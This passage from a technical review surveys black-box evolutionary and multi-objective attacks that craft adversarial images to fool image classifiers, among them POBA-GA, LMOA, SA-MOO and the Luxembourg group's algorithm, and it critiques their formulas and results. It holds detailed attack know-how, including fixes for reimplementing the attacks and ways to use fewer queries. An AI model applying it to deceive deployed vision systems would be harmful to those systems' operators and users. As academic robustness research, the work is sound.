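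Galloway and colleagues give some evidence on confidence itself, but they did not limit the size of the perturbation. They began with random noise and followed the gradient towards each class for 100 steps. Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified the resulting images with 100% confidence, though most of the images were unrecognisable. Adversarial training therefore did not limit confidence on images far from real photographs.

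Strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, did limit confidence. On a CIFAR-10 network that combined weight decay with adversarial training, the same procedure reached only 28.6% to 53.6% confidence, and the images began to look like the classes they were supposed to represent. In the linear example, smaller weights mean a lower slope, so the same movement raises confidence less. A search longer than 100 steps might have reached higher confidence. The network's lower confidence also came with a clean accuracy of only 56%, about 32 percentage points below that of the larger adversarially trained network that Galloway and colleagues used for comparison.

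## Searching with confidence and perturbation in one score

Many score-based attacks rank candidate images by a weighted sum of confidence and perturbation. The weight determines what kind of adversarial image the attack produces, and a good value is hard to guess in advance. Multi-objective search keeps confidence and perturbation as separate objectives and returns a set of trade-offs between them, but it usually needs more queries.

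### How POBA-GA evolves an image

In *POBA-GA*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) built a genetic algorithm around a weighted sum. The algorithm starts from copies of the original picture with random Gaussian noise added. It varies the strength of the noise, the number of noise points and the size of each point so that the copies differ. For ImageNet pictures, the attack uses 5,000 to 15,000 noise points and produces 50 new images per generation for up to 400 generations. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, it uses 50 to 250 points and produces 20 new images per generation for up to 100 generations.

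The fitness function has two phases. Let p₀ be the probability of the true class, and p₁ and p₂ the highest and second-highest probabilities in the classifier's output.

- While the true class still ranks first, fitness = p₂ − p₀.
- Once a wrong class ranks first, fitness = p₁ − p₀ − α·Z/Zₘₐₓ.

Z measures the size of the perturbation, and Zₘₐₓ is the largest Z in the population in the generation where the attack first succeeds. The first phase leaves perturbation size out of the score so that the attack reaches a misclassification quickly, and only the limits on the starting noise keep the perturbation small. In the second phase, α sets how much probability the search trades for a smaller perturbation.

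Suppose two images both fool the classifier. Image A has a probability difference of 0.95 and a relative perturbation Z/Zₘₐₓ of 0.8, while B has 0.60 and 0.3. At α = 0.2, A scores 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79 and B scores 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, so A ranks higher. At α = 3, A scores 0.95 − 2.40 = −1.45 and B scores 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, so B ranks higher. The order changes at α = 0.7. The probability difference is not quite the same as confidence, since a difference of 0.60 can correspond to any confidence from 60% to 80%, depending on the true class's probability.

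The algorithm picks parents by roulette wheel, so an image's chance of being selected is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. In Chen and colleagues' example, six images have fitness values between 0.45 and 0.95, and the best one has a 21% chance of being selected.

Two parents then exchange noise according to a random mask, a matrix of zeros and ones with one entry per pixel. One child takes the first parent's noise wherever the mask is 1 and the second parent's noise elsewhere, and the other child gets the rest. Chen and colleagues apply crossover to every pair because a child that copies its parent would waste a query.

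Mutation multiplies the noise at a few pixels by factors between 0 and 2. It's rare, with a probability of 0.001 on ImageNet and 0.003 on the smaller images. If that is the chance per child, as the formula indicates, an ImageNet attack with 3,800 queries would mutate about four images. Multiplication also can't add noise to a pixel that has none, or change noise that brightens a pixel into noise that darkens it. The search therefore consists almost entirely of recombining the starting noise. With 50 starting images, nearly every pixel has noise in at least one of them, so there is plenty to recombine.

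Finally, the algorithm pools parents and children and keeps the fittest. It stops at the generation limit or when the best fitness passes a preset value.

### Two faults in the printed formulas

The roulette formula works only if fitness values are positive. Suppose three images have fitness −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The total is −1.0, so their chances of selection are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the worst image is the most likely parent. This happens before the first success, when the true class leads in every image and p₂ − p₀ is therefore negative. At α = 3, successful images also have negative fitness until their relative perturbation falls below a third of their probability difference. If the population has both positive and negative fitness values, the formula can give "probabilities" below zero or above one.

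Survivor selection limits most of the harm from choosing poor parents. The fittest of the parents and children survive, so the best image is never lost and the population can't get worse. But the algorithm still uses many queries on the children of poor parents. Drawing parents by rank would avoid this without extra queries.

Survivor selection cannot fix the other fault, because it uses the same fitness values. At α = 3, image B fools the classifier and has a fitness of −0.30. An image that fails to fool it, with the true class 20 percentage points ahead, has a fitness of −0.20, because the perturbation term applies only to successful images. By the printed formula, the failed image outranks the successful one. Just after the first success, when relative perturbations are close to 1, every failed image outranks every successful one, because successful images score about −2 or less and failed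 images cannot score below −1.

The code used in the experiments probably differs from the printed version. Chen and colleagues report untargeted success rates of 95% or more, and say that α generally has no effect on them. The pseudocode for drawing a parent also has a reversed inequality, and would run past the end of the list as written. Anyone who reimplements the attack should rank every successful image above every failed one, and treat the published α as a starting point.

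### The perturbation measure Z

Instead of a norm, Chen and colleagues use an S-shaped function of the change at each pixel and add up the results:

Z = Σᵢ [ 1/(1 + exp(b − a·|δᵢ|)) − 1/(1 + exp(b)) ]

Here |δᵢ| is the change at pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants. The second term makes an unchanged pixel count as zero.

They justify it with a row of nine small pictures in which the same 30 pixels are altered by increasing amounts. The first two look alike, and so do the last three, but there is an obvious change in the middle. The L0 norm is the same for all nine, and the L2 norm grows at a constant rate. With a = 10 and b = 5.8, which they chose to match human perception, raising one pixel's change from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.005 to Z, from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.24, and from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.02.

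Nine pictures are weak evidence that Z measures visibility. Z also ignores where the changed pixels are, so the cat photographs that Sen and colleagues tested are evidence against it as well as against the norms.

Inside the attack, Chen and colleagues set a = 15 and b = 3, which makes Z steepest at a change of 0.2. Their more practical argument for Z comes from running POBA-GA on the ImageNet classifier VGG19, once with Z in the fitness function and once with the L2 norm instead. Both versions succeeded on 96% of images after 5,000 queries, but the version with Z ended with an L2 perturbation about 25% smaller. This seems odd, since the other version minimised L2 directly, but they attribute it to Z exaggerating the differences between small perturbations.

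A simpler explanation is that the same α puts more weight on perturbation size with Z. Reducing every pixel's change from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the L2 norm but cuts Z by 70%. A larger α with the L2 norm might have given the same result. Chen and colleagues also don't report the probability differences for the two versions, so the smaller perturbation may have come from accepting lower confidence.

### What POBA-GA achieved

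On ImageNet, both the probability difference and Z fell as α rose. Chen and colleagues chose α = 3 because the difference was still about 0.9 there and raising α further hardly shrank the perturbation. An average difference of 0.9 means an average confidence between 90% and 95%.

With α = 10 and 54,000 queries, the perturbation fell to roughly a twentieth of its usual size. The success rate held steady, but the probability difference dropped by an unreported amount. Raising α alone had nearly stopped helping at α = 3, so the extra queries probably caused most of the reduction in perturbation.

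The comparison with other attacks includes the following results. Perturbations are per-pixel L2 values in millionths.

| Attack | Access | CIFAR-10 perturbation | CIFAR-10 queries | VGG19 perturbation | VGG19 success | VGG19 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | white-box | 6.9 | – | 0.57 | 99% | – |
| Boundary Attack | labels only | 6.4 | 12,500 | 0.35 | 72% | 125,000 |
| ZOO | scores | 580 | 4,324 | 39 | 90% | 235,272 |
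| AutoZOOM | scores | 720 | 103 | 62 | 100% | 4,647 |
| POBA-GA | scores | 68 | 381 | 15 | 96% | 3,786 |

ZOO and AutoZOOM are score-based attacks that estimate gradients from queries, and AutoZOOM saves queries by searching a compressed version of the image. POBA-GA's perturbations are 2.6 to 11 times smaller than theirs. However, AutoZOOM needs only about a quarter as many queries as POBA-GA on CIFAR-10 and succeeds slightly more often on VGG19.

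On CIFAR-10, four of the seven other attacks produce smaller perturbations than POBA-GA, and three of them produce perturbations about ten times smaller or more. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe POBA-GA as better than most attacks on this dataset. On VGG19, the Boundary Attack's perturbation is about 43 times smaller than POBA-GA's, but the attack uses 33 times as many queries and succeeds much less often. POBA-GA has the smallest perturbation only on MNIST, where its lead over Carlini–Wagner is tiny.

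Part of the gap may arise because POBA-GA also seeks high confidence by rewarding a large probability difference, while the Boundary Attack and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack look only for the nearest misclassified image. The table doesn't report confidence, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

On VGG19, the attack first caused a misclassification after 536 queries on average, so about 86% of its queries went to improving an image that already fooled the classifier. The attack also improved one already misclassified image in a short test on Google's cloud vision service, where 50 generations of 20 images raised confidence in the wrong label from 64% to 83%.

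For a targeted attack, the fitness function uses the chosen class's probability in place of p₁. On 50 ImageNet pictures, this version succeeded in 80% to 84% of cases, depending on the classifier. Chen and colleagues also ran an untargeted version that uses only labels, which succeeded less often and needed many more queries.

### Later attacks with a weight

In their 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues describe a shift since POBA-GA towards attacks that need less feedback. Weighted sums are still common, though. The attack in *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) minimises a penalty that combines the mean squared change with the classification loss. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the least likely class the top prediction. It counts any lead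 above 0.001 in probability as a success, explicitly to avoid spending search effort on confidence.

The most detailed test of the weight itself comes from Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They compared seven general-purpose optimisers, each with a population of 500, on the objective

−log p₀ − α‖δ‖²

where p₀ is again the true class's probability and no value may change by more than ε. First they checked that the problem needs a global search at all. A greedy method that changed one value at a time, restarted from many random seeds on the same image, kept ending at different perturbations of different quality. The problem therefore has many local optima, which is a fair reason to use a population.

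These are the results for a standard evolutionary algorithm on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.2. The perturbation size is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

| α | Success | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0.112 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 0.111 |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.106 |
| 100 | 63.6% | 0.101 |

A small penalty on perturbation raised the success rate by 40 percentage points without changing the perturbation size. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate weight moves the population towards perturbations that cross the decision boundary but stay compact. But the results without a penalty look suspiciously poor. At α = 0, every success at this ε came at the first recorded step, so the starting noise was enough. The average objective was also lower at α = 0 than at α = 0.1 (1.69 against 2.63), even though the penalty is already subtracted from the second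 figure. A search that maximises only the loss should reach at least as high a loss, so the unpenalised runs must have stalled or stopped early.

In the right-hand column, which is easier to interpret, raising α from 0.1 to 100 reduced the perturbation by only 10% and lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points. In this experiment, α gave poor control over the perturbation, and ε had far more influence. At ε = 0.01, no optimiser succeeded on more than about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images at any α. POBA-GA's α seems to work better, probably because its starting noise changes few pixels and its crossover can easily remove unnecessary noise.

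### Perceptual distance as the penalty

Zarzecki and Arabas plan to replace the L2 term with a measure closer to human sight. Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, had already tried this. Their loss is

max(0, f₀ − maxₖ fₖ) + λ·d

where f₀ is the true class's score, fₖ is the score of any other class and d is a perceptual distance. For d they used either 1 − SSIM or LPIPS, which compares the two pictures through the internal features of a neural network. A white-box attack would need the gradient of d, but Li and Chen treat d as another black box and only evaluate it. This costs no queries, because the attacker can compute the distance between two pictures without the classifier.

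The search learns a separate distribution for each pixel over three noise values, −0.05, 0 and 0.05. At each step it takes the best noise pattern so far, redraws about 1% of the pixels in a square patch, and queries the classifier. If the loss falls below the best value so far, the search makes the new noise values more likely; otherwise, it makes them less likely. It stops at the first misclassification.

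On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet50 classifier, the weight λ had a clear effect:

| λ | Success | 1 − SSIM | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 2,534 |
| searched for each image | 100% | 0.009 | 7,678 |

Here the weight works as intended, but each reduction in distortion takes more queries. Searching for the best λ on each image cut distortion to a tenth of its original level and took about 22 times as many queries. LPIPS and a measure of colour difference also fell by 78% or more between the first row and the last. These are better evidence than SSIM, which the attack optimises directly, because neither was in the loss.

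Adding the same SSIM term to other attacks helped much less. On the classifier InceptionV3, with λ = 10, the term lowered 1 − SSIM from 0.280 to 0.260 for the Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches, but raised it from 0.157 to 0.220 for SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient. A penalty only affects which of a search's candidates are selected, and a search that changes every pixel by the maximum amount produces few subtle candidates.

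Li and Chen's attack does not require any confidence in the wrong class. The first part of the loss reaches zero as soon as a wrong class ties with the correct one, and the attack then stops. An attacker who wanted more confidence could replace the zero with a required lead, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack, and let the search continue until the wrong class reaches that lead. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would lower SSIM.

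### Dominance and fronts

A weighted sum has to settle the trade-off before the search begins, and it can miss trade-offs where the front is non-convex. Multi-objective search ranks images by dominance instead. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. Images that no other image dominates form the first front. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on. Here are images A and B from above with three more:

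| Image | Probability difference | Relative perturbation | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.9 | 2 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.6 | 3 |

B beats C on both objectives and A beats D, so C and D fall to the second front. C beats E, so E ranks below that front. Neither A nor B beats the other, so the search keeps both. This ranking does not use α.

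When the next population doesn't have room for a whole front, the algorithm still has to choose which of its images to keep. NSGA-II, the best-known algorithm of this kind, keeps those with few close neighbours on the front, which spreads the population out. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) sorts 50 candidates into fronts at each step. For its adversarial attacks, it picks at random within a front so that the search doesn't settle too early on one strategy.

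Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, made what they describe as the first attempt to build adversarial images this way. They used another algorithm, MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many single-objective problems with different weights and solves them side by side, sharing solutions between neighbouring problems. For each image, it multiplies the shortfall from the best value seen on each objective by that objective's weight, then uses the larger of the two results as the score rather than adding them.

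In the previous section's table, three images had confidences of 50%, 70% and 99% at perturbations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and no weighted sum selected the middle one. If each image is instead scored by its larger weighted shortfall, with weights of 0.6 on confidence and 0.4 on perturbation, the scores are 0.29, 0.20 and 0.40. The middle image is selected because its score is the lowest.

### What the Pareto attacks put on their fronts

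In their first experiment, Suzuki and colleagues used two measures of perturbation as the objectives, the number of changed values and the total change, and required the true class's probability to stay below 20%. They attacked a single CIFAR-10 picture of a frog with a population of 500 over 1,000 generations. Images on the resulting front had from 15 to over 400 changed pixels. The classifier labeled three examples from the front "deer", with confidences of 50.3%, 45.9% and 41.8%. The algorithm as described updates a fifth of its population per generation, so this front would have taken about 100,000 queries.

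The same framework can optimise for other goals. In a second experiment, Suzuki and colleagues minimised three things at once: the average probability of "frog" across rotations of the image, the spread of that probability across angles, and the size of the perturbation. One image from the final front kept the probability of "frog" below 6% at all nine angles they list, from −60 to 60 degrees. Confidence in the top-ranked wrong class at each angle ranged from 44.0% to 96.3%.

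That variation points to a weakness in how these attacks define their goal. Suzuki and colleagues balance attack strength against perturbation, but they measure strength by how far the true class's probability falls, which doesn't ensure high confidence in any one wrong class. In their tests on five ImageNet pictures, one attack got an airliner classified as an aircraft carrier with 94.9% confidence, but the other four produced wrong labels with only 17.8% to 31.3% confidence. In those four, the search had lowered the true class's probability but left the rest spread over many other classes. POBA-GA's fitness function has less of this problem because it includes p₁.

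High-resolution pictures are a second difficulty, because 150,528 values are too many for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Suzuki and colleagues reduced the number to between 848 and 1,424 by changing the strength of wave patterns in blocks of the picture instead of individual pixels. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called LMOA, which runs the picture through a freely available network to find the regions that network relies on, and changes only those. Each candidate consists of a mask marking which values change and a list of the amounts. During the search, two small neural networks learn compact versions of the best masks and lists, which crossover and mutation can then work on.

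LMOA made both ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 misclassify all 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using 10,000 queries per picture (50 images over 200 generations). Its average L2 perturbation was 3.96 on ResNet-101 and 4.06 on Inception-v3. ZOO averaged 4.82 and 7.51, and used more than 220,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were much smaller, at 0.036 and 0.19, but it used 125,000 queries and 30% of pictures were still correctly classified. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, ResNet-101 still classified two correctly and Inception-v3 five after attacks with the method of Suzuki and colleagues, whose noise was also easier to see than LMOA's. In another test, on two pictures, NSGA-II also fooled the networks, but with much larger perturbations than LMOA.

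Li and Chen's experiments support concentrating changes on the object. When they allowed changes only in the background, their attack on ResNet50 needed an average of 3,775 queries instead of 401, and succeeded on 93.8% of pictures instead of 100%.

LMOA also minimises the true class's probability. Wang and colleagues pick the image from each front that fools the network with the smallest total change. For the seven images they list for ResNet-101, the network's confidence in the wrong class ranged from 22.9% to 57.5%. The fronts may well have included images that the network misclassified with higher confidence, but this rule does not select them.

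### Putting the misclassification first

A third attack, from 2023, changes the meaning of dominance. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, wanted to change few pixels with few queries. Their method, SA-MOO, limits the number of altered pixels to 24 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. It moves each colour value in those pixels all the way up, all the way down or not at all. One image then dominates another in any of three cases:

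- it fools the classifier and the other does not;
- both fool the classifier and it has the smaller L2 perturbation;
- neither fools the classifier and it has the lower loss.

The first rule avoids the fault in POBA-GA's printed fitness function because it never ranks a failed attack above a successful one. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 queries, SA-MOO succeeded in 83.3% of targeted attacks, compared with 8.4% for the same algorithm with ordinary dominance. For untargeted attacks, the success rates were similar, at 85.4% and 84.3%, but SA-MOO's L2 perturbation was 7.2, compared with 17.3 with ordinary dominance.

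The likely reason is that the population has only two images. Under ordinary dominance, no image can dominate the one with the smallest perturbation, however far that one is from fooling the classifier, so it can permanently occupy half the population. A population of 50 would be affected much less, so the result doesn't show that ordinary dominance fails in general.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet with 5,000 queries, SA-MOO fooled the MobileNet classifier on 98.2% of images and changed 113 pixels on average. Ordinary dominance had the same success rate but changed 134 pixels, and its L2 perturbation was about 70% larger. Williams and Li also found that removing crossover made no difference, which is unsurprising with two images. In practice, SA-MOO is close to a random local search with a good rule for comparing images.

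The method is also hardly multi-objective any more. The three rules rank any two images unless they tie exactly, so each front holds a single image and leaves no trade-offs to choose from. Once an image fools the classifier, its confidence no longer counts, so the search will accept any loss of confidence for a slightly smaller perturbation. An attacker who needs confidence could redefine "fools the classifier" as reaching a required probability and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

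### Weighted sums and Pareto search compared

None of these experiments compares a weighted sum with a Pareto search on the same classifier, with the same number of queries and the same measure of confidence. The closest is Williams and Li's comparison of SA-MOO with the Homotopy attack, a white-box method that adds a weighted penalty on the number of changed pixels to its loss. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the Homotopy attack succeeded in 13.8% of what appear to be the targeted attacks, compared with 44.2% for SA-MOO. But the Homotopy attack was designed for many more queries, so the weighting may have little to do with the difference.

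A single weighted sum takes fewer queries than a Pareto search. POBA-GA used about 3,800 queries per ImageNet picture, LMOA used 10,000, and the early method of Suzuki and colleagues used far more. A Pareto search has to spread its population along the whole front, including the end where the picture has hardly changed and the classifier still labels it correctly. Images at that end are useful to an attacker only as material for crossover. A limit on the true class's probability, such as the 40% that Suzuki and colleagues imposed in some experiments, helps keep the search away from them.

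The advantage shrinks if the attacker doesn't know the right α. Running POBA-GA with three different values would take about 11,400 queries, more than LMOA uses for a whole front. An attacker can also store every image that a weighted-sum run evaluates and extract a front from them afterwards without more queries, though most of the images will lie near the single trade-off set by α.

In principle, the Pareto search gives the attacker better control, because it shows how much more perturbation each increase in confidence requires on a particular image. The attacker still needs a rule for choosing among the results, and LMOA's rule of taking the smallest successful perturbation in effect gives confidence no weight. *OASIS* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, applies a more balanced rule. It uses NSGA-II to search for sequences of attack methods with a high success rate and a small change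 to the text. It then picks one compromise from the final front with TOPSIS, a standard method that ranks options higher the closer they are to the best value on every objective and the farther they are from the worst. TOPSIS also uses weights, but the attacker can change them after the search without sending new queries. *OASIS* runs its search once on a local model and reuses the chosen sequence on other targets, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for each one.

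Better measurement would make these comparisons easier. Dong and colleagues list hypervolume as a common measure for multi-objective methods. With two objectives, it is the area that the front dominates, up to a fixed reference point, so a front that offers more confidence at the same perturbation gets a higher value. The image attacks above rely mainly on success rates and average norms, which are based on one adversarial image per original and give little information about the rest of the front. Other recent work applies multi-objective methods to different trade-offs. *MOS-Attack* (2025), for instance, treats several loss functions as the objectives.

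An attacker often doesn't need to weight confidence against perturbation size or find a Pareto front. One option is to maximise the strength of the attack with a fixed limit on each pixel's change. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which evolves one perturbation to fool a classifier on many images, describes this simpler version of its problem alongside a Pareto version. The other option is to stop the search once the wrong class reaches a set probability τ.

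## Evolving an image until the wrong class passes a set probability

A search that stops at a probability threshold τ doesn't need a weight to balance confidence against perturbation size. The size of the final perturbation depends mainly on the search's starting point and step size. A group at the University of Luxembourg has tested this approach on ordinary photographs in a series of studies up to 2025. An earlier experiment ran the search without an original picture to stay close to.

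### High confidence without an original picture

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures from scratch and scored them only by the probability that a network assigned to a class. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best picture so far for every class. At each step it mutates a copy of a randomly chosen stored picture and sends it to the network. If the copy scores higher for any class than that class's stored picture, it replaces that picture. A single run can therefore evolve pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

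They represented the images in two ways. One treats each pixel value as a separate number and starts from random noise. The other uses a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric, repeating patterns.

On MNIST, both versions quickly produced pictures that look nothing like digits but reached 99.99% confidence. The pixel version took fewer than 50 generations. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the pixel version had a median confidence of only 21.59% across the classes after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of them. The pattern version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. It did worst on cats and dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a picture that raises the probability of one spaniel also raises another's,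 and softmax splits the total between them.

A confidence of 99% is therefore no evidence that a picture resembles the class, or anything else. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier divides the space of possible pictures among its classes. Each class gets a region much larger than the part containing real photographs, and a picture deep inside that region can get a high probability however strange it looks. This means that high-confidence images are plentiful, and an attacker's main difficulty is finding one close to a particular photograph.

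Nguyen and colleagues added the evolved pictures to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network, and evolved new pictures against it. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference on MNIST, but a single round on ImageNet cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures on a website using the same pattern-making method. The network had apparently learned to detect the method's style, which would be little help against a search that starts from a photograph.

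### The Luxembourg algorithm

Chitic's thesis describes a targeted attack that starts from a photograph. An image is "good enough" once the target class ranks first, which can happen long before the image is τ-strong. In one example, the attack started from a llama and targeted agama, a kind of lizard. When agama first ranked highest, its probability was between 11% and 24%, depending on which of four networks was attacked.

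The algorithm works as follows.

1. Fill the population with identical copies of the original picture.
2. Give each image a fitness of A·pₜ − B·d, where pₜ is the target class's probability, d is the distance from the original, and A and B are weights. A version for structural similarity adds B·SSIM instead.
3. Sort the images into three groups. In a population of 160, the best 10 are the elite and pass unchanged to the next generation. The worst 80 drop out, and mutated copies from the other groups replace them. The remaining 70 are the middle class, and half of them mutate.
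4. To mutate an image, draw the number of pixels to change from a distribution that usually gives a few and occasionally gives many. Change each by a small amount, within ±3 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and ±1 on ImageNet. Some versions also limit the total change to any value.
5. Swap a random rectangle between pairs of images outside the elite.
6. Stop when the target probability of the fittest image reaches τ, or at a set number of generations.

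In the first CIFAR-10 experiments, the weight on the target probability drops when that probability passes 0.001 and again when it passes 0.01. The aim is to reach the target class first and improve similarity later.

A fixed weight could stop the search at the start. Suppose A is 1 and B is 10⁻⁵, a value the group used for B in later runs. Changing a single colour value by 3 subtracts at least 3 × 10⁻⁵ from the fitness. If the change doubles the target probability from 6 to 12 in a million, it adds only 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the original image still ranks higher.

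For ImageNet, Chitic used a simpler solution and set A to 1 and B to 0, so the fitness is the target probability, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Tiny probabilities are no longer a problem, because the algorithm only ranks the images, and going from 6 to 7 in a million improves an image's rank just as going from 60% to 70% would. A gradient-based attack can't rely on ranking, which is why Carlini and Wagner had to replace probabilities with logits. But with B at 0, the fitness doesn't penalize distance from the original, so the image stays close only because the search starts there, takes small steps and stops at τ.

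Chitic also compared the algorithm with a more conventional one that replaces at most 32 of the 160 images per generation. On four pairs of classes, with ten runs each, the Luxembourg version needed 8% to 25% fewer generations, but it creates 150 new images in each one. If the attacker queries the classifier only about new images, the conventional algorithm needs roughly a quarter as many queries. It would be the better choice for someone who pays for each query or wants to avoid notice.

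### Reaching 95% on CIFAR-10

The first experiments attacked VGG16, a network that classified 93.56% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. Chitic took one picture from each of the ten classes and evolved it towards each of the other nine, with τ = 0.95 and no limit on generations. All 90 attacks succeeded, in 5 to 124 generations.

The thesis follows one of them, from dog to horse, in more detail. The log-odds compare "horse" with all the other classes combined.

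| Probability of "horse" | Log-odds | Generation, L2 version | Generation, SSIM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006% | −12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 26 | 21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 32 | 24 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 34 | 25 |

In the L2 version, the log-odds rose at a nearly steady rate, by 0.46 per generation over the first 26 generations and 0.37 over the last eight. The probabilities of "dog" and "horse" added up to about 1 throughout, so this was in effect a two-class problem, like the earlier linear example of raising confidence. However, this evidence comes from only one run of each version.

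In *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost later repeated each of the 90 attacks ten times, again with τ = 0.95 but with a limit of 7,000 generations. Of the 900 runs, 869 succeeded. Including failed runs, the average number of generations ranged from 290 for the horse picture to 2,793 for the deer picture.

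These numbers are much larger than in the first experiments. The same dog picture took 280 generations on average to be classified as a horse, compared with 34 in the run above. The two versions weight the fitness function differently, which may explain the gap. Generation counts from different versions of this algorithm can't be compared directly.

The 31 failures fell into two groups. In 22 of them, all starting from the deer picture, the target probability never exceeded about 0.01%. The other nine were attempts to turn the bird into a "dog", and their target probability got stuck between 93.7% and 95%. With a threshold of 0.93, those nine would have counted as successes.

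The distance penalty may have held them back. When the probability is already high, it rises very slowly as the perturbation grows, while the penalty keeps rising, so at some point another step lowers the fitness even though it raises confidence. The algorithm also checks only the fittest image against τ, so it could miss a less fit one that had already passed. An attacker could avoid both problems by dropping the penalty near the end and checking every image.

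The success of an attack depends heavily on the starting picture. Nine of ten attempts to turn the original deer picture into "truck" failed, but in a second series with 50 different deer pictures, the same change took an average of only 1,139 generations. That series included 4,500 attacks, using 50 pictures per class, and 98% succeeded. Chitic and colleagues then ran each of the 87 failed attacks ten more times. At least one new run succeeded for 28 of them, so some failures were due to chance in the random numbers, but the other 59 failed every time.

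### Ten ImageNet networks at 75%

The largest test in Chitic's thesis covers ten ImageNet networks. Each network was attacked using ten pairs of original and target classes, with ten photographs per pair, for 100 attacks per network and 1,000 in total. The threshold was τ = 0.75, the population was 40 and the limit was 10,000 generations. Chitic also tracked the two easier goals in each run by recording when any wrong class first became the most probable and when the target class did.

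| Level reached | Success rate | Average generations | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class ranks first | 97.0% | 2,183 | 2,436 |
| Target class ranks first | 96.8% | 2,712 | 2,790 |
| Target class has at least 75% | 92.8% | 3,417 | 3,132 |

By these averages, going from first place to 75% probability takes 705 more generations, an increase of 26%. The thesis calls this the remaining 26% of the total, but it is 21%. The increase varied from 16% on ResNet152 to 41% on DenseNet121. The first row is a by-product of a search aimed at one particular class, so it is weak evidence of how many generations a dedicated untargeted attack would need.

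The 26% is also too low, because each average covers only the runs that reached that level. About 40 runs got the target class into first place but did not reach 75% within 10,000 generations. They raise the average in the second row and are missing from the third. Counting each of them as 10,000 generations, the least it could have needed, raises the average for 75% to about 3,680 and the increase to at least 36%.

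With an elite of 10 in a population of 40, each generation has up to 30 new images, so an average successful attack sends the network about 100,000 queries. About 21,000 of these are used to raise the wrong class from first place to 75% probability, more than five times what POBA-GA used for a whole untargeted attack. A larger population would have needed even more queries. In a preliminary test on VGG16, a population of 160 took 2,256 generations instead of 2,957, but by the same calculation it used almost four times as many queries.

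The success rate is much higher than the results of Nguyen and colleagues might suggest. Their pixel search ranked images by the same kind of score but usually ended at low confidence. However, they attacked a different network, searched for 1,000 classes at once and averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image, so the comparison doesn't show that a photograph is an easier starting point than noise.

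### What the L2 figures measure

The thesis's printed formula for L2 sums the squared differences between pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale but omits the square root.

The figure of 3,132 makes sense only as a Euclidean length, with the square root already taken. If it were a sum of squares, the length would be 56, or 0.22 on the 0 to 1 scale. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which minimises this length, needed an average of 0.96 on ImageNet to reach the decision boundary. A black-box search with no penalty on distance is unlikely to find a change four times smaller while also reaching 75% confidence. As a length, 3,132 is 12.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 8 levels out of 255.

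That perturbation is large by the standards of white-box attacks because similarity has zero weight. Mutations that do nothing for the target class can still spread through the population, since the search doesn't penalize them. The distance therefore partly reflects how long the search ran. Between the target class reaching first place and reaching 75% probability, the distance grew by 12% and the number of generations by 26%. This is roughly what one would expect if random changes were accumulating, since their total length grows with the square root of their number.

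So the 3,132 in the table is an upper bound, probably a loose one, on the perturbation that 75% confidence requires. A second phase that removed unnecessary changes while keeping the probability above τ would almost certainly lower it. Chitic reports that the changes are unnoticeable, but this was the researchers' own judgement, which they did not test on other people.

### Why the last stretch can be cheap

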